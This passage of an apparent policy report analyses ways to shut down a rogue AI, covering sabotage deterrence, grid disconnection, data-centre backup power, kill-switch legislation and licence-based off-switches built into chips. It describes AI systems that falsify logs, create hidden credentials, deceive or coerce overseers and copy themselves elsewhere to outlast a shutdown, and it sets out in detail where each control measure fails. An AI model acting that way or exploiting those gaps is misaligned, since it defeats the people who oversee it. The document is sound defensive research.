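Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a government would dare to carry out the threat. They point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

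Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar American warnings as evidence that deterrence can work without precise red lines. They observe that nobody has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack, even though the government never said exactly what would provoke a nuclear response. But those warnings threaten retaliation, while MAIM relies on attacking first. If the warnings do deter attacks on the grid, they might also deter a rival from sabotaging an American data centre, which would undermine MAIM.

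Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, raised another objection in an earlier essay. A country that stops its AI project loses about as much as it would if a rival destroyed the project, so it may prefer to keep going and hope to finish first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even then, because the racing country would have to spend money on protection and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of the more modest claim that a threat may be worth having if it makes a race slower and more expensive. Such a threat still does not let a country block a rival's AI.

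The RAND researchers also fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other so anxiously that it attacks by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja think the race itself creates this danger and MAIM would give it some structure. They may be right that the danger would exist without MAIM, but it does not follow that openly threatening sabotage would reduce it.

Past events don't settle the matter. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to hold back Iran's nuclear programme, which included Stuxnet. The two countries were at war by March 2026, but sabotage was only one part of a long dispute. The drone strikes came after that war began, so we can learn little from them about how a country at peace would react to an attack on its data centres.

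Mazarr proposes instead that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep pace in AI development, and disperse and protect their data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make the AI industry more resilient. Both plans would protect the sites that must stay vulnerable for MAIM to work. Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no country faces a sudden defeat. He concedes that a single dramatic threshold could change how governments behave, and in that case a promise of restraint might not last long.

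### Last-resort options against a rogue AI

MAIM is aimed at a project whose location a rival knows. A system that had escaped its developers and copied itself around the world would be much harder to counter. The RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three extreme responses that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. It assumes that the AI poses an imminent and catastrophic threat.

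Nuclear explosions in space could produce an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer finds the effect on computing very uncertain, partly because ordinary buildings provide some shielding. The pulse could do enormous damage to electricity supplies, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of an attack on them. He adds that the pulse would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back. If the AI could recover from backups, a country might have badly harmed itself without stopping the AI.

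A global internet shutdown could make it harder for the AI to spread and coordinate. It would also disrupt services that people depend on, and it probably would not be complete, because the internet has many alternative routes and no single owner. Vermeer's remaining option is to release specialised AI programs that hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing resources. These programs would do less collateral damage if they worked, but nobody knows whether they would work, and people might lose control of them too.

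He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan together before a crisis and concentrate on preventing one. Gruetzemacher (2026) reaches a related conclusion in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. He separates incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible", and for the second group he recommends investing in resilience immediately to limit what an AI could attack.

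Vermeer's conclusion applies only to an AI that has already spread widely or is about to. He excluded strikes on power and computing sites because they would be hard to carry out globally, and cutting power to individual data centres because it is a local measure. He still thinks such local measures are likely to be a critical part of an overall strategy against rogue AI.

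## Whether cutting the power stops an AI data centre

People who worry about rogue AI often name cutting the power to a single building as the last resort, a far more modest measure than shutting down the internet. It can work if someone cuts the power between the computers and the site's batteries and generators. Most discussion is about cutting the grid connection, which leaves that backup supply in place.

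### From the order to the chip

Before a US official can act to stop an AI system running in a commercial data centre, somebody has to notice that the system is out of control. The company running it usually has the best evidence, but a system that falsified its own logs could hide the problem from that company too.

Cutting the power also requires finding the machines. A cloud company knows which of its servers a customer is renting, but one customer may use several sites or cloud companies. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), points out that running a finished model takes far less computing than training it. The sites that could host a rogue system are therefore smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than the sites that could have produced it.

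Once the official has found the site and has legal authority to act, they can send the order to either the electricity company or the data centre's operator. The electricity company's control room would open the breakers on every line that feeds the site, or send a crew to do it. This can fail if the site has a second feed that the order omits, or if the remote link is down, as it was at the Polish wind and solar farms. Even if every breaker opens, the site's batteries and generators keep the chips computing. The electricity company can do nothing more because its equipment stops at the edge of the site.

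The operator's staff have better options, since they can turn off the servers over the management network, switch off the output of the UPS, or open the breakers between the UPS and the racks. Those breakers are downstream of both the batteries and the generators, so opening them cuts power to the servers at once, except in racks with their own batteries. But the operator may refuse, or nobody may answer the phone at night. If an intruder or the AI system has taken over the management network, someone has to go to the breakers and open them by hand.

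Afterwards, an authority that doesn't trust the operator would need its own people on site to keep the breakers open.

### Two faults in Virginia

Northern Virginia has one of the world's densest clusters of data centres, and data centres there have twice switched quickly to backup power after faults on the grid.

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects a power line from surges, failed on a high-voltage line. The line's breakers opened and reclosed several times, as they normally do in case a fault has cleared. The fault remained, so the voltage in the area dipped six times in 82 seconds, and about 1,500 megawatts (MW) of data-centre load left the grid. The *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, found that the data centres' own equipment had moved the load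 to backup power and that the utility had not disconnected any of it.

Much of the load stayed off the grid because of a control scheme that counts voltage dips. After a set number, typically three within a minute, the scheme switches a data centre to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 MW disconnected at the third dip and did not return for hours.

The larger event came on 22 July 2026, when a conductor pulled loose on another line in the region, apparently because incorrectly tightened bolts had caused a joint to overheat. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, a presentation for the regional grid operator PJM, puts the load that moved to backup at about 3,800 MW, the most PJM has ever seen. That was nearly 4% of demand across PJM's system, which covers all or part of 13 states.

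The load dropped off the grid in two waves. The first was 2,970 MW. This loss of demand raised the voltage, which drove off another 1,099 MW about a minute later, according to PJM. Some accounts give a lower total. Henry's *Large Load Risk*, for example, reports roughly 3,000 MW, which is close to the first wave alone. PJM brought the imbalance between supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, and the data centres returned to the grid within half an hour.

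Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, describes the same kind of event from the data centre's side in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026). Backup power takes over, and the site "keeps computing without dropping a transaction". He cites NERC's count of two more losses above 1,000 MW in 2025, so such events are fairly routine.

These events are good evidence that opening the grid breaker would not stop most large data centres. They are weaker evidence about a long cut, because the sites could return to grid power when they chose. Grid operators also measure load from outside, so their figures can't show whether every hall kept running. Backup power sometimes fails, as it did at Google's London site, but an official planning a shutdown could not count on that.

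### Batteries, diesel and gas

A rough calculation shows how much energy a site needs to store. Take a data centre that draws 100 MW, with batteries that must carry it for five minutes while the generators start. The batteries have to supply

100 MW × (5 ÷ 60) hours ≈ 8.3 megawatt-hours.

A large diesel generator burns roughly 0.27 litres of fuel per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Running the site for 48 hours would therefore take

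100,000 kW × 48 hours × 0.27 litres per kWh ≈ 1.3 million litres.

That would fill about 43 road tankers of 30,000 litres each. A site storing only enough for 12 hours, the minimum that most sites aim for, would need about 324,000 litres. Either way, the generators burn 27,000 litres an hour, so deliveries of nearly one tanker an hour would keep the site running.

An authority that cut the grid connection and stopped fuel deliveries could estimate when the site would lose power. The operator could delay that moment by turning off other work. If the AI system needed only 5 of the 100 MW, enough fuel for 12 hours at full load might keep it running for up to ten days, though cooling and inefficient engines would shorten that somewhat.

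Twelve hours is also much longer than it takes to copy a model. A large model could plausibly be two terabytes, which would take less than half an hour to send over a connection of ten gigabits per second. To stop a system from copying itself elsewhere, somebody has to cut the site's network connections before the grid supply, or at the same time.

Some AI developers have installed gas turbines because they could not get a large enough grid connection quickly. If a site runs entirely on its own turbines, the electricity company has nothing to disconnect, so an order to cut the power has to go to the site's operator or the gas supplier. Gas can be easier to cut off than diesel because gas sites usually store little fuel and depend on a pipeline that can be shut. But some turbines can also burn diesel, and a site may keep a grid connection and diesel generators as well, in which case stopping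 it from outside would mean cutting off grid power, gas and diesel.

### The Brown University ladder

Colgan and colleagues set out six responses to a rogue AI system, from the most precise to the most disruptive.

| Rung | Action | Who has to act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer or the company using the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
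| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it from networks or cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has passwords or accounts that no person knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are already running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
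| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and the building's operator | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computing abroad |

The paper is mainly about moderately dangerous systems, because officials might quickly set legal obstacles aside in a threat to civilisation. In the paper's example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. The developer has no operational control over the adapted system. Over several weeks, the system breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It creates new credentials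 for itself and feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

The first three rungs fail in this example for related reasons. Colgan and colleagues stress that a capable system could itself cause several failures, by deceiving or coercing the people who would order a shutdown or by compromising the computers that would carry it out. Engineers would call this a common-cause failure, and it means that six rungs give much less protection than six independent safeguards would.

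The paper concludes that cutting grid power is "at best a weak backstop", and that if companies do not act voluntarily, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts. It identifies five failure modes, including difficulty locating the system, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainty. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that a court order might take so long that the system could copy itself elsewhere first. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work at all if a system can move to new machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

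Heatmap News reports the paper's claim that grid rules do not allow an industrial site to be disconnected urgently. Events in July 2026 suggest that this claim is too broad. During hot weather, a federal emergency order let transmission owners disconnect data centres with backup generators from the grid as a last resort, to avoid power cuts for homes. On 2 July, PJM warned large customers that they might have to switch to their own generators within 15 minutes, according to S&P Global. A later order combined this authority to disconnect data centres with permission for power plants to exceed their emission limits. *July Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski, 2026) lists that order among PJM's successes that month.

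Grid managers therefore have procedures for taking a data centre off the grid quickly. But the order was meant to relieve an electricity shortage, and it applied to sites that could keep running without the grid. Stopping an AI system this way would need a different legal basis, and even then the backup generators would stay on. This supports the paper's view that the grid is a weak backstop, though the main obstacles are legal authority and backup power, more than the ability to disconnect a site.

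*There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* is more optimistic. It argues that control over the power supply is a useful extra safeguard because it fails in different ways from software controls, and that it matters most where dangerous AI depends on large, visible sites that need official permission. That is a fair description of frontier training, but it fits the Brown example poorly because a mid-sized firm renting part of a building would hardly stand out in a utility's records.

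### Levels of intervention

*AI Kill Switches*, a CSET explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), sorts shutdown measures by level, from the chips and buildings to the software and networks through which an AI system acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the people with the technical ability to carry out a shutdown order, who may not be the system's developer or owner.

Measures at every level can be narrow or broad. An owner can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre at the infrastructure level, and one address or a large group of them at the network level. Opening the breaker for a single row of racks might disturb fewer people than cutting a building's internet connections, even though the Brown ladder puts electricity at the top because cutting it is so disruptive. A switch built into the chip could be narrower than the breaker.

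Feldgoise and colleagues want officials to match the measure to the incident. Officials would need to know where the incident comes from, the least disruptive measure that would stop it, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked. In an emergency, finding out who controls the measure could take the longest, because the electricity company, the building's operator, the cloud company and the firm renting the servers may all be different, and only some of them will have a contact at the others.

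Companies are also trying to remove people from the shutdown process. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed its response system after AI agents escaped their intended controls and together compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI now aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automation could save the hours people would spend finding and persuading one another, but it would still depend on accurate monitoring and working software, which are the first things to fail in the Brown example.

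### What the laws and proposals would switch off

Governments have two kinds of measure, and neither reliably cuts power to AI chips. AI bills require developers to stop a model but let them choose how. Under electricity rules, officials control a data centre's grid connection, but the data centre may still run on its own generators.

| Measure | Status | Who can give the order | What has to stop | Backup power |
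|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill before Congress | Secretary of Homeland Security | The model, or users' access to it | Not mentioned |
| Texas SB 6 | Law since 2025, with some rules still in draft when last published | The state's grid operator, through the utility | The site's use of grid electricity | Allowed |
| Federal emergency order, July 2026 | Temporary | PJM, through transmission owners | The site's use of grid electricity | Expected |

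The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access to it and shut it down. According to DW, a developer could comply by cutting power, or by disabling or slowing technical processes. The bill also matters for physical control because the Department of Homeland Security would have to verify that a company had obeyed an order, through an audit, an on-site inspection or similar checks.

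The bill would not help much in the Brown example. It applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop. A mid-sized firm would fall below that limit. The developer would probably be above it but could not control the firm's copy. The owner of the building has no duties under the bill unless it also runs the AI system. The department could change these definitions each year, so it might close the gap later. It would also have to publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days, which could cover breakers and generators.

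In California, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September 2026 to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. Feldgoise and colleagues list the order, along with bills in both houses of Congress, among recent proposals to require such switches. The order is in effect, but the switch is still a goal.

A British proposal to let the government switch off the most powerful models would also need a technical way to do so. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* describes a legal kill switch without the technical means to enforce it as "a declaration rather than a control". It adds that a model's capabilities may already have spread beyond the reach of any order, especially if anyone can download the model.

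Texas has the most concrete rules, although AI safety was not their purpose. A 2025 law lets the grid operator remotely disconnect data centres when the grid is under extreme stress, so people call it a "kill switch", according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*. New large customers must have the equipment and procedures for this before they connect, according to Foley & Lardner's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads*.

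Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* lets the grid operator have the utility tell a large customer either to run its own backup generators or to use less power, but only after the operator has used nearly all the other services available on the market. A data centre that starts its generators has complied and can carry on computing, so the law's nickname is misleading if the aim is to stop the computers. The disconnection equipment could still help an authority with another legal reason to cut the supply, if the authority also had a way to stop the generators, such as a physical lockout.

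Texas regulators are still writing the detailed rules. Boldt reports in *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* that the Public Utility Commission published a draft connection standard in March 2026 for new loads of at least 75 MW. According to the Texas Register, the commission has adopted a separate rule for large customers that share a site with an existing power plant. Since 1 August, Texas has also required large electronic loads to stay connected through brief voltage dips, which should make events like those in Virginia rarer in Texas.

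Federal regulators want similar standards nationwide. In July, FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) gave NERC until 31 December 2026 to propose rules for computing loads. In 2027, NERC expects to set minimum requirements for riding through dips. These rules are meant to protect the grid, but they would also require the owners and operators of large data centres to register, giving officials a list of whom to call. The drafts differ on the minimum size for registration, which Savalia gives as 20 MW and Wharton as 50 MW. A site running a single rogue system could be smaller than either.

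### Harm to other people

The most immediate objection to cutting power is that it harms people who have nothing to do with the rogue system. In the Brown example, the system runs in a shared building, so cutting the power would also stop the other computers there, which might belong to a bank or a hospital. The outages in Singapore and near Chicago showed how far the effects of losing one data centre can spread.

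An order to shut down many sites could also harm the grid. In Virginia in 2026, the first wave of disconnections raised the voltage enough to cause a second. Savalia explains that power stations already running at their minimum cannot easily reduce output when demand vanishes. Even a shutdown that worked perfectly inside the buildings would cause the same loss of demand, so whoever ordered it would have to warn the grid operator or turn off the sites in stages. NERC warns that reconnecting large loads without a controlled plan could also cause problems.

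The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further. This could plausibly happen if attackers gained control of the switch. A remote switch that can turn off important computing is an attractive target, and the attack on the smaller Polish heat plant showed that intruders can use remote channels. If hospitals or air traffic control came to depend on AI, a false shutdown order could be as dangerous as the AI system the switch was meant to stop.

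These are good arguments for narrow, local switches, and for backup arrangements that don't need AI. The Kill Switch Act goes some way towards this by requiring the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, as well as gradual measures such as slowing a model down or moving essential work to an earlier version. A breaker that a person has to open by hand would also be a much poorer target for attackers than a remote command. But narrow measures require officials to know accurately where the system is running. Otherwise, they may have to choose between a broad shutdown and no shutdown.

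### Who should be able to give the order

Frazier's objection that lawmakers have not settled who may use a kill switch, or when, is only partly true of the Kill Switch Act. The Act gives the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. They would first have to decide that an incident had occurred. An incident could mean at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, but an order could also come before any such harm, if a system had hidden its actions from a monitor or interfered with a lawful shutdown.

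The definition is still broad. It includes a system pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, which could describe many ordinary software faults. The response has to be proportionate, but the department would initially decide for itself whether it is.

The government has already shown it can stop a model without such a law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check the nationality of all its users, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent rules for using it.

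That case weakens the idea that the United States has no fast way to stop a model. The shutdown worked because the developer was willing to obey and still controlled its systems, which places it on the third rung of the Brown ladder. It is weak evidence that the same approach would stop a model that someone other than the developer is running, or one whose owner has lost control.

It also makes the fear of misuse more credible. TechRound cites the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic, which a federal judge found was probably unlawful retaliation for protected speech. An administration willing to punish a company that way might also switch off its models. Supporters of legislation can reply that a written law with reports to Congress and court review is safer than improvised uses of export controls. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, argues that companies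 could continue to innovate under such rules while being accountable to their users.

Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have to obey an order immediately, even while appealing. It would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would then have five days to answer. If it didn't answer, the request would count as refused. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day. The fine might persuade a reluctant company to comply, but if a company has lost control of its own servers, somebody still has to go to the building and open the right breakers.

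## Off-switches built into AI chips, and who else could use them

A shutdown order works only if somebody at the site carries it out. Some researchers therefore want to build the switch into the AI chip, so that it stops unless an outside authority keeps renewing its permission to run. Nobody on site would have to cut the power. But whoever controlled that permission, or stole it, would control every chip that depended on it.

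### Stop commands and continuing permission

A chip whose off-switch requires a stop command keeps running until the command arrives, so anyone who wants to keep it running only has to block the command. The Polish wind and solar farms kept generating after they lost remote control for much the same reason.

A dead man's switch turns a machine off unless someone keeps it on. A train's brakes, for example, come on if the driver stops pressing a pedal or handle. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) uses this arrangement for AI chips because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip in an unknown location that its owner has shielded and disconnected from the internet. A stolen chip would stop when its permission ran out, even if nobody was looking for it.

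A chip that shuts down only on command keeps running if it loses communication, so it is fail-as-is. A chip that needs continuing permission to run stops if lost communication prevents renewal. This is fail-safe if "safe" means off, but it gives the owner one more way to lose service.

### How the embedded switch would work

The design places thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout an AI chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero, so the operation it controls is unavailable.

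To get an allowance, the block generates a nonce, a random number used only once. A controller on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks and sends them, probably through the chip's owner, to an authoriser such as a national regulator. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for each nonce with a private key. The block checks the signature with the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them, and then adds a set amount to its allowance. Each operation subtracts one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working until it receives another licence.

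The nonce prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, renewing twice a day for five years, would use about 36 trillion licences. With 128-bit nonces, the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is about one in 10²⁵.

Only the blocks themselves need to be secure. An intruder or an AI system that had taken over the server's operating system, its baseboard management controller and the site's network could interrupt the supply of licences but could not make new ones. This is a large advantage over most ways of turning off a server remotely, which depend on at least some of that software.

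The blocks would also take up little space. Petrie estimates that each needs about 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking signatures. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor, has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would use

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80 billion = 0.5% of the chip.

Having so many blocks is meant to make tampering impractical. Someone trying to unlock a chip would have to defeat thousands of separate circuits without damaging the logic beside them, and repeat the work on every other chip.

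The main opponent in the paper's threat model is a secret, non-state project with about $1 billion and strong hardware skills, trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. A more ambitious version covers a state that possesses the chips and does not mind being caught. The design must also prevent anyone from using the blocks to stop legitimate work, leak data or alter results.

If an AI system goes wrong on properly licensed chips, the authoriser would have to notice and stop issuing licences. The chips would then keep running until they had used up their allowance.

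### How long the chips would keep running

The delay depends on how much allowance a chip can hold and how often the authoriser tops it up. A chip that holds 48 hours of allowance and gets a top-up every 12 hours always has 36 to 48 hours left. If the authoriser stopped issuing licences, the chip would run for that long and then stop. An outage of the licensing service would not stop the chip if it lasted less than 36 hours.

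| Allowance when full | Time between top-ups | Time to stop at full speed | Longest harmless outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 45 to 60 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 2 days | 12 hours | 36 to 48 hours | 36 hours |
| 30 days | 1 day | 29 to 30 days | 29 days |

A licensing scheme can't both stop chips quickly and tolerate long outages. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore communications. Such licences would be useful against theft or smuggling but would expire far too slowly to stop an AI system that was copying itself elsewhere.

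The times in the table also assume that the chip runs at full speed. The allowance is measured in operations rather than hours, so it could last ten times as long on a chip running at a tenth of full speed.

An authority could avoid the delay by cutting the power as well as withholding licences. Because the allowance returns to zero when a chip powers on, even a brief interruption would lock the chips, and restoring the electricity would not unlock them. Embedded switches could therefore keep undamaged servers off without a guard, which breakers alone cannot do. Someone would still have to interrupt the power downstream of the batteries.

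### Firmware licences

Embedded blocks require a new chip. An earlier paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024), proposes a simpler version that manufacturers could add to existing chips through a firmware update. Each licence is a small signed file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and a limit on clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The chip rejects any licence whose number is not higher than that of the last one it used.

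The paper estimates that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six months, and that manufacturers could deploy the system within a year. A hardware version would take two to four years. The firmware version relies on common security features such as secure boot, which lets a chip start only with firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and rollback protection, which blocks older firmware. Nvidia's documentation indicates that the H100 has both.

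Memory could be a problem because the chip needs a permanent record of used licences, and the safest place for it may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence used one bit and 100 bits had to last five years, a licence would have to last about 18 days. Petrie suggests that chips without suitable memory could ask the regulator for permission each time they start, but this makes the system more complicated.

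Firmware is also easier to get wrong. If the manufacturer signs and releases one flawed version, owners who have not installed a later version can keep using it indefinitely. Something similar happened in 2021, when Nvidia limited how well some graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency and then accidentally released a developer driver that removed the limit on one model.

Determined owners could also attack the chip physically, although doing this to thousands of chips might be expensive and unreliable. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed the MAIM theory of mutual sabotage, also recommends firmware that disables chips after tampering or an unauthorised move. The firmware is meant only to supplement export controls by reducing the number of smuggled chips that work.

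### Slowing a chip down

A complete shutdown also stops harmless work on the same chip. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani et al., 2026) therefore proposes reducing a chip's performance in steps. Officials who were unsure whether an AI system was dangerous could slow it down while they investigated.

The method uses four controls to restrict the fast memory that keeps data close to a chip's processing circuits. One shrinks a shared memory called the L2 cache, another slows its responses, and a third limits how much data it can deliver. The fourth limits access to smaller memories inside the chip's processing units.

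The controls affect different phases of a language model's work. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size reduced performance by 80% while the model was processing a prompt but had almost no effect while it was generating the answer. Making the cache eight times slower reduced performance mainly while the model was generating the answer. An authority that wanted to slow both phases would have to combine controls. Each change took effect within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond.

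These results come from a simulation of Nvidia's A100, an older AI processor, running models rather than training them. A dangerous system slowed by 80% would also still be able to finish a one-hour task in five hours.

The paper's threat model includes an AI system with broad control of the server's software, and assumes that neither the system nor a human attacker can alter the chip's hardware. The trigger could come from a detector on the chip, which would require advances in understanding how models work. It could also be a command from an outside authority, though Ma and Forzani acknowledge that an adversary may try to block it. If the command were blocked, the chip would stay at full speed. A designer could avoid this by making the chip slow down when its licence expires. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND proposal of this kind, in which an unlicensed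 processor would fall to 1% of its performance.

### What exists today

There is no public evidence that any manufacturer has built one of these off-switches into a product, although some of the parts are for sale.

| Mechanism | Status |
|---|---|
| Secure boot and rollback protection | In products, including the H100 |
| Licences that unlock processor features | Intel has sold them commercially |
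| Firmware licences for AI chips | A paper design that would use existing security features |
| Graded throttling | A paper design tested in a simulator |
| Embedded security blocks | A paper design, with research circuits for some parts |

The commercial precedent is Intel On Demand, which required customers to buy licences for certain chip functions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a licensing system already deployed commercially. It shows that licences can control what a processor does, but it is weaker evidence that such controls are secure, because a company that wants a paid feature has much less reason to attack the lock than a state whose AI programme depends on getting past it.

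In April 2026 Ansari rated embedded off-switches as "requires R&D", a category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years.

O'Gara and colleagues warn that manufacturers are meanwhile producing more and more chips without these controls. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia chips doubles every ten months. At that rate, chips sold before the controls were introduced would provide only about 4% of the computing power four years later. But they could still train any model that developers had previously trained on them.

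### What all the blocks share

Thousands of blocks protect well against someone attacking one chip with laboratory tools, but much less well against a failure that affects all the blocks at once. The Saudi safety controllers, with their three matching processors, had the same weakness. If 10,000 blocks use the same public key, a thief who obtains the corresponding private key can unlock every one.

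Petrie recommends keeping private keys in tamper-resistant hardware, requiring several parties to approve each licence, and using different keys for different batches of chips. An attacker might also destroy the keys, which would disable the chips permanently. Encrypted backups stored in different places would protect against this, but each copy is another target for theft.

The licensing service would be another shared dependency. After a power cut, every block would start with no allowance, so a site with 100,000 chips and 10,000 blocks in each would need a billion signed nonces to return to full operation. Storage checks delayed the recovery from Google's London outage, and a site with embedded switches would have to wait for the licensing service too. Operators could keep a satellite link or carry licences to the site on storage devices, as Petrie suggests for network failures.

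A design error could be harder to fix than an outage. Identical security blocks could share a flaw, as the two PLCs in London did, and engineers can't correct a finished circuit the way they can a PLC's program. Petrie wants auditors to examine the final design and take apart a sample of manufactured chips, mainly to find unauthorised changes. He accepts that faulty blocks could stop legitimate work.

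Other designs put the shared weakness in a different place. Ansari compares the blocks with a single "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure, which would control everything entering or leaving the AI chip. One enclosure is easier to strengthen than thousands of exposed circuits, but it is a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. His cheapest option adapts performance counters already on the chip, but he considers it the weakest against a determined attacker because firmware can access those counters.

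Smugglers could get valid licences without defeating any of this technology if an official at the regulator believed their false applications. Petrie expects random inspections to find some of the missing chips, and the regulator could then stop renewing those chips' licences.

### The December 2026 cryptography statement

Signed licences also depend on the mathematics behind the signatures. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the middle of 2027, several years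 earlier than they had planned.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already confirmed the discovery. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called it new and valid and said it concerned algorithms currently in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not identify the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

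The discovery matters for embedded off-switches because their main design uses the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), a common way of signing messages. If the discovery let someone forge those signatures, they could make their own licences without stealing a key. The statement doesn't show that this is possible. Much of internet security uses other algorithms, and a theoretical weakness may still be too expensive to exploit.

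Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published two days before the statement, offers suggestive evidence. It announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use ECDSA with the P-256 curve. Google referred to "increased urgency" but did not connect the change to the laboratories' findings. It also recommended replacement keys that meet an older US government standard, which still allows ECDSA with a larger curve. Petrie's paper does not specify a curve. It is therefore too early to call the design broken, but manufacturing millions of chips that rely on ECDSA alone would be unwise.

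Forged licences, if they became possible, would keep chips running when they should have stopped, but would not help anyone turn chips off. The failure could be hard to notice, because a regulator that withheld licences might assume the chips were idle.

Fixed hardware makes such a problem much worse. The main design builds the public key into the circuit so that nobody can change it, which also prevents an authority from replacing it. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that on 2 December the US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to identify equipment they can't patch, and stressed that being able to replace cryptography matters as much as its strength. Firmware licensing has an advantage because an update could introduce a new signature scheme, but only if the scheme protecting the update is still secure.

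Moving every block to one newer scheme would leave the same kind of dependency. Otto reports that separate Anthropic research, published that week, weakened the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. The research offered no practical attack but left the company "somewhat less confident" in the standards over the long run. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, but did not affect any system in use.

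Petrie anticipated this risk and recommends putting several kinds of block on each chip. Some would use quantum-resistant signatures, and others would share a secret key with the authoriser. Another kind would use no cryptographic algorithm. It would hold 10,000 secret bits, also known to the authoriser, and each licence would have to contain the 50 bits selected by the nonce. About 100 licences over five years would reveal at most half of the bits.

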